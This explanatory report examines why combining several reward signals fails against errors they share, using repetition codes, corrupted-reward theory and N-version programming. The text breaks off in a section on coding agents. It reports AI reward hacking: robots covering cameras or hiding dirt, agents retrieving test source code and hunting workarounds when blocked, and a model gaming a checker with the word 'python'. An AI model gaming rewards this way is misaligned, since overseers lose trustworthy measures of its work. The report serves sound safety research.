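# Multiple reward signals and correlated failures: why combining proxies does not stop behaviour that fools them all

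## Why use several reward signals for one goal

Developers train many AI systems using a reward signal, a number that a sensor, a program, another model or a person may compute. Training makes behaviour that earns a high number more common. The true objective is what the designers want, such as a helpful answer or a clean room, and they can usually state it only informally. Since they cannot measure it directly, they reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists some familiar proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code.

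Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. It is common enough in current systems that companies keep statistics on it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In its November 2026 reports, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes a fictional office-cleaning robot that has become a standard illustration. The robot can check the state of the office only through its own imperfect view, so its designers reward it for seeing no mess. It can earn that reward by cleaning, but also by closing its eyes or putting something opaque over the mess. If the reward is instead for each mess it cleans up, the robot might make new messes to clean.

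The obvious response is to write a better reward. Another response in the same paper is to write several rewards and make the robot satisfy them together.

### The 2016 proposal

Amodei and colleagues list "Multiple Rewards" as one of ten preliminary remedies for reward hacking. They suggest that a combination of rewards may be harder to hack and more robust than a single one. The rewards might all compute the same mathematical function on separate physical devices, or they might be different proxies for the same informal goal. The designer could combine them by averaging, taking the minimum, taking quantiles such as the median, or some other method. In this report, an aggregation rule is any rule that turns several scores into one. Amodei and colleagues also caution that some bad behaviours may still affect all the reward functions in a correlated manner.

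They ran no experiment on the idea, and their modest claim, "more difficult to hack", is about as much as anyone could have promised. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, later gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Almost no proxy meets this definition when the system could follow any policy (a rule or model that chooses its actions), including policies that act partly at random. Two reward functions that rank these policies differently can meet it only if one of them is constant, and a system can learn nothing from a constant reward. If a designer averages three rewards at every step, the average is itself a reward function, so the same theorem applies. Combining signals can make exploitation rarer or harder, but it cannot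 rule exploitation out in this strict sense.

Even so, the idea is still in use. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists splitting one overall score into several explicit parts as one of the main current remedies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further and trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of learned reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

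### What copies protect against, and what different proxies protect against

The 2016 paragraph mentions copies and different proxies together, but they fix different faults, and a designer who chooses the wrong kind gains very little.

Suppose the office has two cameras, each connected to its own copy of a program that counts visible messes. If one lens fogs up, or the robot drapes a cloth over it, the other camera's program keeps counting. Copies therefore protect against a device that is broken or altered. Amodei and colleagues describe a more direct case of tampering, in which a game-playing agent alters the sensor that counts its score. A second sensor that the agent couldn't reach would give a different count.

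Suppose the designers notice that a robot's success at cleaning is normally proportional to the amount of bleach it uses, so they reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is the paper's example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A second bleach meter does not help, because the first meter is already accurate and the problem is the choice of measure. Adding a different proxy, such as a dust sensor, does protect against a badly chosen measure, because pouring bleach down the drain removes no dust.

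The bleach example also shows why people choose bad measures. Bleach use tracks cleaning as long as nobody rewards it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the behaviour of some baseline policy, and it defines hacking relative to that baseline. So a designer who tests several proxies on ordinary behaviour will find that they all look fine, and will learn little about where each one fails.

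*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. In reward gaming, an agent exploits a reward function that gives some behaviour the wrong reward. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, including the observations that go into it. The paper suggests that tampering may need separate solutions that strengthen the hardware, software and feedback rather than make the measure more accurate.

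In practice, a design can have one kind of protection without the other. A designer might compute two quite different proxies, the number of messes and the share of floor that looks polished, from a single camera's video, but a cloth over the lens would disable both. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a similar problem in an experiment where a robot was supposed to grasp objects while a person judged its behaviour on video. The robot instead held its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person watching. A second person watching the same video would probably have made the same mistake, but a second camera at the side would have shown the gap. (OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.) The protection a second signal gives therefore depends on where it becomes separate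 from the first, such as at the camera or only at the person judging the video.

### Three signals for a clean room

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the proposal. A robot cleans a room, and three signals score the result from 0 to 10: a camera that detects visible mess, a dust sensor that samples the exposed floor, and a rating from the person who uses the room. The robot can clean honestly, cover the camera, or sweep the dirt under the carpet. The second column of the table gives the true value of each action, which is the score an inspector would award after a thorough search. None of the three signals is based on this score.

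| Behaviour | True value | Camera | Dust sensor | Occupant's rating | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cleaning | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Covering the camera | 2 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Sweeping dirt under the carpet | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the camera is the only signal, covering it wins with a score of 10. With the other two signals added, covering the camera gets a mean of 5, a median of 3 and a minimum of 2. Honest cleaning gets 8, so it wins under any of the three aggregation rules. The rules can correct the camera's mistake because it is a separate error, one that a single signal makes and the others do not.

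Hiding dirt under the carpet, however, scores 9 under all three rules and beats honest cleaning every time. Each signal is 7 points too high here. This is a shared error, which engineers also call a common-mode error, meaning that all the signals are wrong about the same behaviour in the same direction. The three signals work in quite different ways and are partly independent, but they all depend on the exposed surface of the room, and none covers what is under the carpet.

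How much the two extra signals help depends on what the robot tries. They are a complete success if it only ever tries honest cleaning and covering the camera, raising the room's true value from 2 to 8. If it also tries the carpet, the winning behaviour changes but the room is as dirty as it was without the extra signals. The protection therefore becomes less effective as the robot searches more thoroughly. Current AI agents do search in this way. Rogero describes agents that could not find leaked test answers on the web and went to the code-sharing site GitHub for the test's source code. When developers restricted GitHub, the agents looked for workarounds.

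The choice of aggregation rule matters for separate errors. Under the maximum, the covered camera wins again with its 10. Under a weighted mean, the winner depends on the weights. If the dust sensor and the rating split the remaining weight equally, covering the camera beats the carpet only when the camera's weight is above roughly 0.87. But no weighting makes honest cleaning win, because the carpet scores nine on all three signals and so always has a weighted mean of nine.

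### Why no averaging rule removes a unanimous error

That last remark applies to many averages besides weighted means. In 1821 the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy required only that an average lie between its smallest and largest inputs. Alonso, Montes and Diaz-Vazquez (2026) recount this in *On the formal definition of average function for interval data* and list the mean, median, minimum and maximum among the classical examples. Rules with this property are called "internal", and they include every quantile.

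Write v for the true value of a behaviour, and suppose that every signal overstates it by the same amount e. Every score is then v + e. For any internal rule A,

min(v + e, …, v + e) ≤ A(v + e, …, v + e) ≤ max(v + e, …, v + e).

Both ends equal v + e, so the result is also v + e, and the error is not reduced. This holds for any number of signals, so three hundred would do no better than three.

The same problem arises when the errors are unequal. If every signal overstates the value v by at least e, the lowest score is at least v + e, and an internal rule cannot return less than the lowest score. Even the minimum, the most cautious internal rule, keeps the smallest overestimate.

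Most real errors will be a mixture. Let the score from signal i be v + s + dᵢ, where s is the part of the error that all signals share and dᵢ is the part peculiar to signal i. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, defines a class of rules for which adding the same number to every input adds that number to the output. The mean, the median and the minimum all belong to it. For such a rule,

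A(v + s + d₁, …, v + s + dₙ) = v + s + A(d₁, …, dₙ).

The rule does its work on the d terms, where it may do a great deal of good. The s passes straight through.

A designer does not have to use an internal rule, and could instead mark a behaviour down when the signals disagree, for instance by subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. Covering the camera then drops from 5 to about 1.4, which is below its lowest score. The carpet keeps its 9, because its three scores are equal. Multiplying the scores does not help either, since the carpet gets 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 and honest cleaning gets 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. Marichal calls a rule unanimously increasing if its result never falls when an input rises, and always rises when all the inputs rise. The carpet beats honest cleaning on every signal, so it scores higher under every such rule.

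The remaining option is to reject 9, 9, 9 outright because such high agreement is suspicious. This could also reject a spotless room, since a rule that receives only those three numbers must give both rooms the same result. Wang and colleagues make this point more generally about rewards for language models. They argue that an evaluator compresses a rich objective into a score, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score.

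The missing information has to come from a signal that errs differently on the carpet trick. Including the inspector's score with the other three leaves honest cleaning at 8 and gives the carpet trick 9, 9, 9 and 2. The carpet trick's mean drops to 7.25 and its minimum to 2, so honest cleaning wins under both rules. The carpet trick still wins under the median, which stays at 9 because three of the four scores are wrong. The choice of rule therefore matters again, but only once some signal disagrees with the others.

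Checking under every carpet takes a lot of work, which is why the designers wanted proxies. In a separate discussion of oversight, Amodei and colleagues consider a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the rug. They propose combining frequent, easily collected signals with rare but reliable evaluations. In their view, the robot would then no longer benefit from hiding dirt, because doing so breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward.

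The cases that follow range from the repetition code of information theory to physical sensors, and we use them to test how often real signals share their errors. For each case, we examine what the designers duplicated, what the signals still had in common, how much protection the redundancy gave, and which failures it did not prevent.

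## The repetition code and when copying a signal protects it

The simplest way to protect a message from noise is to send it several times, which information theorists call a repetition code. They can calculate exactly how much each extra copy helps, but the benefit depends on conditions that a set of reward signals may not meet.

### Sending a bit three times

MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces the repetition code with a faulty disk drive. The drive returns each stored bit, a 0 or a 1, wrongly with probability p = 0.1. Its owner could buy better parts or store every bit three times, writing 000 for a 0 and 111 for a 1. Suppose the owner writes 000. If the drive returns 010, a majority vote gives 0 and corrects the error. If it returns 110, the vote gives 1, and nobody notices the mistake.

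No decoding rule does better than the majority vote here, as long as 0 and 1 are equally likely to begin with. Each 1 received multiplies the odds that the original was a 1 by (1 − p)/p, which is nine when p = 0.1, and each 0 divides the odds by the same factor. Two 1s and a 0 therefore leave odds of nine to one in favour of 1, and the value with more votes is always the more probable one. Multiplying these factors is correct only if the flips are independent, so that an error in one copy does not make an error in another more likely. The majority value is also more probable only if p is below 0.5, because otherwise the factor is not greater than one. If p is above 0.5, voting gives a worse result than reading a single copy.

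With an odd number of copies n, the vote fails when more than half of them flip. There are C(n, k) ways to choose which k copies flip, and each has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The probability of a wrong result is therefore

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n.

With three copies and p = 0.1, the probability that a majority vote gives the wrong bit is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028. With five copies it is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.0086. MacKay's target error rate is about 10⁻¹⁵, low enough for someone to read and write a gigabyte a day for ten years with little chance of an error. Reaching it takes about sixty copies, which means using sixty noisy drives to store one drive's worth of data.

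### A cause that reaches every copy

Suppose now that with probability c = 0.01 something makes every copy wrong at once, such as a fault in the circuit that reads them all. The rest of the time the copies flip independently, as before. The majority vote is then wrong with probability

c + (1 − c) P(n).

| Copies | Flips the vote always corrects | Error with independent flips only | Error with the common cause added | Share of errors due to the common cause |
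|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 9% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 27% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0086 | 0.018 | 54% |
| 9 | 4 | 0.0009 | 0.011 | 92% |
| 61 | 30 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.010 | almost 100% |

The first two extra copies remove about two thirds of the errors. Adding more than nine copies gains almost nothing, because the common cause keeps the error rate from falling below 0.01. An engineer who tested a single copy would think the common cause unimportant, since it accounts for only one error in eleven, but it accounts for nearly all the errors with nine copies. An engineer who trusted the calculation that assumes independent errors would expect the 61-copy drive to fail once in 10¹⁵ readings, when it fails once in a hundred.

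The common cause also makes agreement much weaker evidence. If five copies flip independently and all agree, they are wrong about once in 59,000 times. With the common cause added, they are wrong about once in 59. With 61 copies, a unanimous result is wrong in about 86% of cases. Independent flips usually leave about six copies in the minority, so all 61 are right together only 0.16% of the time, while the common cause makes them all wrong 1% of the time.

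Rejecting a suspiciously unanimous result could not work for the three signals in the cleaning example, but it can work for a disk drive because the engineer knows how often healthy copies disagree. The check still fails if the common cause changes the bit before the drive copies it. About six of the 61 copies then differ from the rest, as they would if the bit were correct, so the wrong bit passes the check and the error rate settles at 0.01 again.

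### Random flips and chosen flips

The repetition code also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on probabilities. A majority vote among n copies corrects up to (n − 1)/2 flips, rounded down, wherever they occur. *Binary code rate bounds via classical–quantum channels* (2026) gives the general rule that if any two valid codewords differ in at least d places, the receiver can correct every pattern of fewer than d/2 flips. The codewords 000 and 111 differ in three places, so the receiver can always correct one flip.

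Richard Hamming set this standard in 1950, and it treats errors as if an adversary had placed them. Claude Shannon's 1948 model treats errors as random and requires only that decoding nearly always succeed. The 2026 paper warns that the two standards are not interchangeable, because a rare arrangement of flips can defeat a code that usually corrects the same number of random ones.

As an illustration, MacKay sends a picture of 10,000 bits through the noisy channel in three copies. The channel flips about 3,000 of the 30,000 transmitted bits, and about 3% of the decoded bits come out wrong. An opponent who could choose where to place the same 3,000 flips would spoil 1,500 bits of the picture, or 15%, because two flips are enough to spoil one bit. If the sender had sent each bit only once and the opponent could still alter a tenth of what was sent, only 10% of the picture would be wrong. Against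 this opponent, three copies are therefore worse than one, and adding more copies raises the damage toward 20%.

Better codes than repetition exist, but they also handle random errors better than errors chosen by an adversary. *Optimal-Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (2010) compares the two cases by rate, the number of message bits per transmitted bit. If a channel flips a quarter of the bits at random, the best possible rate is about 0.19. If an adversary chooses which quarter to flip, the achievable rate falls towards zero as messages get longer.

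Three copies are safe against one flip, and 61 copies are safe against thirty. These guarantees don't account for how hard the flips are to cause. If one act flips every copy, neither guarantee helps. Protection therefore depends on how many separate acts or accidents it takes to flip a majority of the copies.

### Spreading a burst over many codewords

In practice, errors often come in bursts. A scratch on a disc spoils many neighbouring bits, and the 2010 paper says that codes designed for random errors "fail miserably" against such bursts. Engineers deal with them by interleaving, or rearranging the bits so that the copies of any one bit are far apart.

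Take the seven-bit message 0010110. Stored in the obvious way it becomes

000 000 111 000 111 111 000,

and a scratch that flips three neighbouring positions can destroy all three copies of one bit. With interleaving, the drive writes the whole message three times:

0010110 0010110 0010110.

The scratch now hits three different bits once each, and the vote corrects them all. Any single scratch up to seven positions long does no harm. A scratch of eight positions damages two copies of one bit, so the vote gets that bit wrong. Compact discs use a more efficient code than repetition, but they spread their data out in the same way. A player can correct a burst of about 4,000 bits, or 2.5 millimetres of track.

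Interleaving works because the engineer knows that scratches run along the disc and roughly how long they get. It doesn't add copies or prevent flips, and it doesn't protect against a fire or a fault that changes the message before the drive writes it.

### Reward sent through a corruptible channel

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to reward. In one of its examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

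They divide the robot's world into states, such as being in the shower or being in the kitchen. The true reward Ṙ(s) is the reward that state s deserves according to the designers' intentions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observed reward R̂(s) is the number the robot receives. A corruption function C connects them:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

Cₛ returns the true reward in a healthy state, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy would in the same world.

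Their first theorem is an impossibility result. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any policy π,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

In the worst case, even the best policy can be at most twice as good as the worst one. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The mirror world's corruption function reverses this change, so the robot observes the same numbers in both worlds and behaves the same way. It therefore misses in one world whatever true reward it gains in the other. A robot that avoids the shower because the reading looks suspicious is no better justified than one that avoids baking cakes, because it can't tell which reading is false.

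Learning therefore needs some limit on corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made certain states safe, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. These limits are still not enough for ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that, for any q above one, there are sets of possible worlds where the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of risky states. With a hundred risky states, of which only two may be corrupt, the robot can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1, even though it can reach any state, stay where it likes and choose from many good states. The same is true of an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true one. Both kinds of agent learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state, so they can't check the shower's reading against one taken elsewhere.

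The recovery result removes that restriction. In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, an agent in one state can receive readings about other states. The robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. At most q of the risky states are corrupt as places to observe from, and every other state gives either a correct reading or none. The theorem states that some policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if each state s′ meets at least one of these conditions:

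- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from at least one safe state;
- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

The agent must also be able to reach any state from any other in finite expected time. By a further theorem, under the same conditions, the average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero.

The second condition is the repetition code's guarantee in different notation. With n = 2q + 1 observing states, a majority vote can correct (n − 1)/2 = q wrong readings. If at most one state can be corrupt, three observing states are needed, and if at most ten can be, 21 are needed. Everitt and colleagues' proof is that at most q readings are wrong and all the correct ones agree, so the correct reading wins the vote. As in Hamming's model, the corrupt states can be anywhere, and they can all give the same false reading.

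Fewer observers are sometimes enough. In one of the paper's examples, at most one of two states is corrupt, and the agent gets the same readings from both. Those readings must be true, because they could be false only if both states were corrupt. In general, if at most q observers are corrupt, q + 1 matching readings must be true, but it takes 2q + 1 observers to guarantee that many matches.

The arrangement also resembles interleaving. The short circuit spoils every reading the robot takes in the shower, but those readings are about many different states, so each state loses only one of its votes.

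Unlike majority voting, the theorem allows one safe observer to settle the question alone, but the designers must know which observer is safe. In the cleaning example, designers who knew the inspector was safe could have ignored the three fooled signals.

The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that corruption depends on where the agent observes from, not on what it observes. Everitt and colleagues consider this natural for faulty sensors but say that an irrational human or a mistaken evaluation probably needs different assumptions. Dirt under the carpet is one such case, because people in the kitchen, the hall and the garden may all judge the room from the same misleading view of its floor. Every observing state then gives a false reading, so all the observers are among the q corrupt states and there can never be more than 2q of them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled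 Approval* (2020) makes a similar simplifying assumption, that the corruption does not depend on which action the agent asks about. The paper finds that even then, incentives to tamper prevent standard algorithms from learning the best policy.

The agent also has to assume the value of q. Everitt and colleagues point out that without such an assumption, it cannot tell a world with no corrupt states from one where all the states are corrupt in a consistent way. They also assume that the agent cannot change which states are corrupt, and leave the case where it can as an open question. A robot that could carry the fault from the shower into other rooms might eventually make most states corrupt.

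### How search changes the risk

A noisy channel flips bits regardless of whether the errors would fool the decoder, but training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour whose score is mistakenly high.

Everitt and colleagues show this in a small simulation on a grid of 25 tiles. Four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. Empty tiles are worth 0.1. After a million steps, an agent using Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009. It spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, though it would have earned about ten times as much true reward by standing on an empty one.

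They also tested a quantilising agent, which picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, its true reward averaged 0.765, though the result varied widely between runs. They note that this randomisation would not have helped if the corrupt states had been scattered at random. It helps because a maximising agent is drawn to the states where the reward is inflated.

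Similar differences appear when developers train language models. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to do decimal arithmetic, using an automatic checker they had deliberately made unreliable. The model Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct checker. With a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, it still reached 82.2%. With a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python", it finished at 0.6%, down from 20.6% before training. It had learned to write Python-like code and then put an arbitrary number in the output block.

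The repetition formula uses only the error rate p, which was a poor predictor of how well the models learned in these experiments. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one. When Egashira and colleagues limited this to one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models ended up worse. A flaw can also do no damage if the model never triggers it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and it learned about as well as it did with the correct checker.

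Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model the random case in *Rate or Fate?*. They define J as the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model, training reaches the same final accuracy whenever J is above zero, and noise only slows it. When J is below zero, training makes the model worse. If the checker flips its verdicts with probability p in both directions, J equals 1 − 2p, so J is above zero exactly when p is below 0.5, which is MacKay's condition. When p = 0.1, a vote among three independent copies raises J from 0.8 to 0.944. By this theory, the copies speed up training but do not change its final accuracy.

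Random errors can do more harm in actual training than the theory predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only a delay. Even so, the review concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. If a model can learn to produce wrong answers that are accepted, training may stall or collapse, sometimes even when the initial error rate is low.

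Copying a reward signal works best against random errors, which usually do the least harm in training, so it does little to prevent reward hacking. Three copies of the faulty checker would all accept "python", so a vote among them would too.

Enough search can also raise the chance of a wrong result from the 0.01 floor to nearly 1. In the disk drive, the common cause occurs with probability 0.01, and the owner does nothing to seek it out. Suppose instead that one behaviour in a hundred fools every copy and gets the top score. A system that tries one behaviour at random has a 1% chance of picking such a behaviour. If it tries 100 independently and keeps the one with the highest score, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and with 500 tries the chance is more than 99%. The number of copies does not affect these chances.

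### When the original message is wrong

A repetition code starts with the correct bit. The owner of the disk drive knows what to store, and every error happens afterwards. A designer who uses proxies has no correct value to copy, because nobody was able to write down the true objective.

Copying a wrong original makes the result more consistent but not more accurate. With 61 copies and independent flips, the vote returns the stored bit with an error probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, whether or not that bit was right. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the shower's corruption function gives 1 whatever the true reward is, so no decoder can recover the true reward from that output.

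Different proxies can supply information that the others lack, unlike the copies in a repetition code, which all carry the same message. But at least one proxy has to respond to what matters, as the inspector's score responded to the dirt under the carpet.

To protect reward signals the way interleaving protects a disc, a designer has to work out what could mislead several signals at once and how far its effects would spread. A power failure affects every device on the circuit, so a backup device needs a separate supply. A programming mistake affects every copy of the program, so moving a copy to another machine doesn't help. The nearest equivalent of distance in that case is to have different people write separate programs for the same task.

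## Separately written programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers have tried this remedy since the late 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. All N programs run on every input, and a voter selects the output that most of them give. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway signalling, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor protection among the method's uses.

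How much the vote helps depends on whether the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two programs fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹². For a system that runs once a second, that means about one failure in 100 million hours. If the three programs always failed on the same runs, the system would fail about once in 280 hours, as often as a single program.

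### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1986 John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published a test of the independence assumption. Twenty-seven students at the two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, the Launch Interceptor Program. The program takes a set of radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and determines whether to launch a missile. A version fails on an input if any of its 241 output bits is wrong.

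Each program first had to pass a test on 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they drew a different 200 for each program so that this test would not filter out a common fault. They then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs generated to match what people at Boeing considered realistic use.

The programs rarely failed, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 post on the Shape of Code blog, reports that two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected under independence. The difference is about a hundred standard deviations.

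All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart, so contact between classmates doesn't explain them. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student who had none.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to their causes. Some programmers made equivalent logical errors. Others made apparently different errors that still caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases were difficult in several parts of the problem. By Bishop's count, the most widespread fault appeared in only four of the 27 programs.

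### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent the method, and several of his former students disputed the result for years. They objected that the programmers were students doing a class project, that the task was small, and that 200 acceptance inputs were too few. They also said that Knight and Leveson had imposed none of the development rules that N-version programming requires. In UCLA's experiment, six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

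Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA had used students too, and that both tasks were small by industrial standards. The 200 inputs were only an entry check, since the students had already tested their own programs. They mainly objected to what UCLA had counted, because a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. They could find no sign that UCLA had tested for such failures. UCLA's 64-page specification had also prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

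The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the programs in the majority make similar errors. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails when it produces no result. That is right for a flight controller, which must always produce an output. Joseph's definition may suit training better, because a developer can discard an answer when the graders disagree about it. The choice of definition makes no difference on a yes-or-no question, because two wrong programs always give the same wrong answer.

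The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs also found that failures were not independent, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on that team. The critics had a stronger case on development rules. Bishop reports that a later flight-control experiment, run under a stricter version of UCLA's rules, had no specification faults left after acceptance testing. Its average group of three programs was at least 13 times as reliable as a single program, compared with four times in the NASA experiment. But the improvement was 19 times in Knight and Leveson's experiment, which had no such rules, so the task must matter a good deal too.

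### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A year before Knight and Leveson's paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why separate work doesn't guarantee separate failures. They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program, and define θ(x) as the proportion whose program fails on input x. A program picked at random fails on x with probability θ(x). Two programs picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that arrive in use, this gives

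P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds it. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that programmers who never communicate write programs for the same task. Each program fails with probability 0.1 on 1% of inputs, independently of the others on any given input, and never fails on the rest. One program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. If failures were independent over all inputs, two programs would fail together on 0.001² = 0.000001 of them. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times as many. The failures are correlated because a failure by one program is a sign that the input is hard, so the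 other is more likely to fail too.

In all three cases in the table, a single program has a failure rate of 0.001. In the last column, the hard inputs are rarer, at one in 600, but 60% of programs fail on each one.

| Programs voting | All inputs equally hard | 1% of inputs defeat 10% of programs | 1 in 600 inputs defeats 60% of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.000003 | 0.00028 | 0.00108 |
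| 5 | 0.00000001 | 0.000086 | 0.00114 |

In the middle column, voting still helps, but three programs cut the failure rate by a factor of less than four, when independent failures would give a factor of more than 300. In the last column, the failure rate rises towards one in 600 as more programs vote, because most programmers get the hard inputs wrong. Eckhardt and Lee also describe this case, though they thought it highly unlikely. In an example they considered more typical, five programs reduced failures about 100-fold, while the independence formula predicted a reduction of more than 100,000-fold.

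Their averages assume that inputs arrive as they do in ordinary use. Someone who could pick the inputs could cause far more failures, as with the chosen flips in the repetition code. If every input were hard, three randomly chosen programs in the middle column would give a wrong majority 2.8% of the time instead of 0.028%. Training a model against three separately written graders carries the same risk.

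Bishop describes another cause of joint failure, in which a program's logic hides internal errors on some inputs. This can happen without a shared mistake or a hard input. Suppose a program outputs 1 if any of several internal conditions is true. An error that wrongly makes one condition true affects the output only when all the others are false, which happens on a fraction P₀ of inputs. If two programs have unrelated internal errors at rates a and b, their visible failure rates are aP₀ and bP₀. They fail together at a rate of abP₀, which is 1/P₀ times the rate of abP₀² expected if their visible failures were independent. The Launch Interceptor task has many such steps, and Bishop estimates that they could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred. Knight and Leveson's tenfold excess is within that range, so similar thinking among programmers may account for only part of it.

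Failures can also be negatively correlated. Bishop describes a later analysis by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller in which the inputs that are hard to handle can differ between development methods. Programs written by different methods could then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Bishop's own group found pairs of faults like this in a reactor-protection program. One fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so they never caused failures on the same input.

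### AI agents as the programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students, using the original specification, the 200-input check and a million random inputs. They ran 23 models across five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), and each model attempted the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the check. Most of the other 21 produced no usable program, and four ran but gave a wrong answer.

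Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If their failures had been independent, about 115 such inputs would be expected. This comparison understates the correlation because one poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps between it and the others account for about 85 of the expected 115. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

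Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three. For example, a circle of radius 3 encloses the points (−3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), but the circle through all three has radius 5. If the given radius is 4, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

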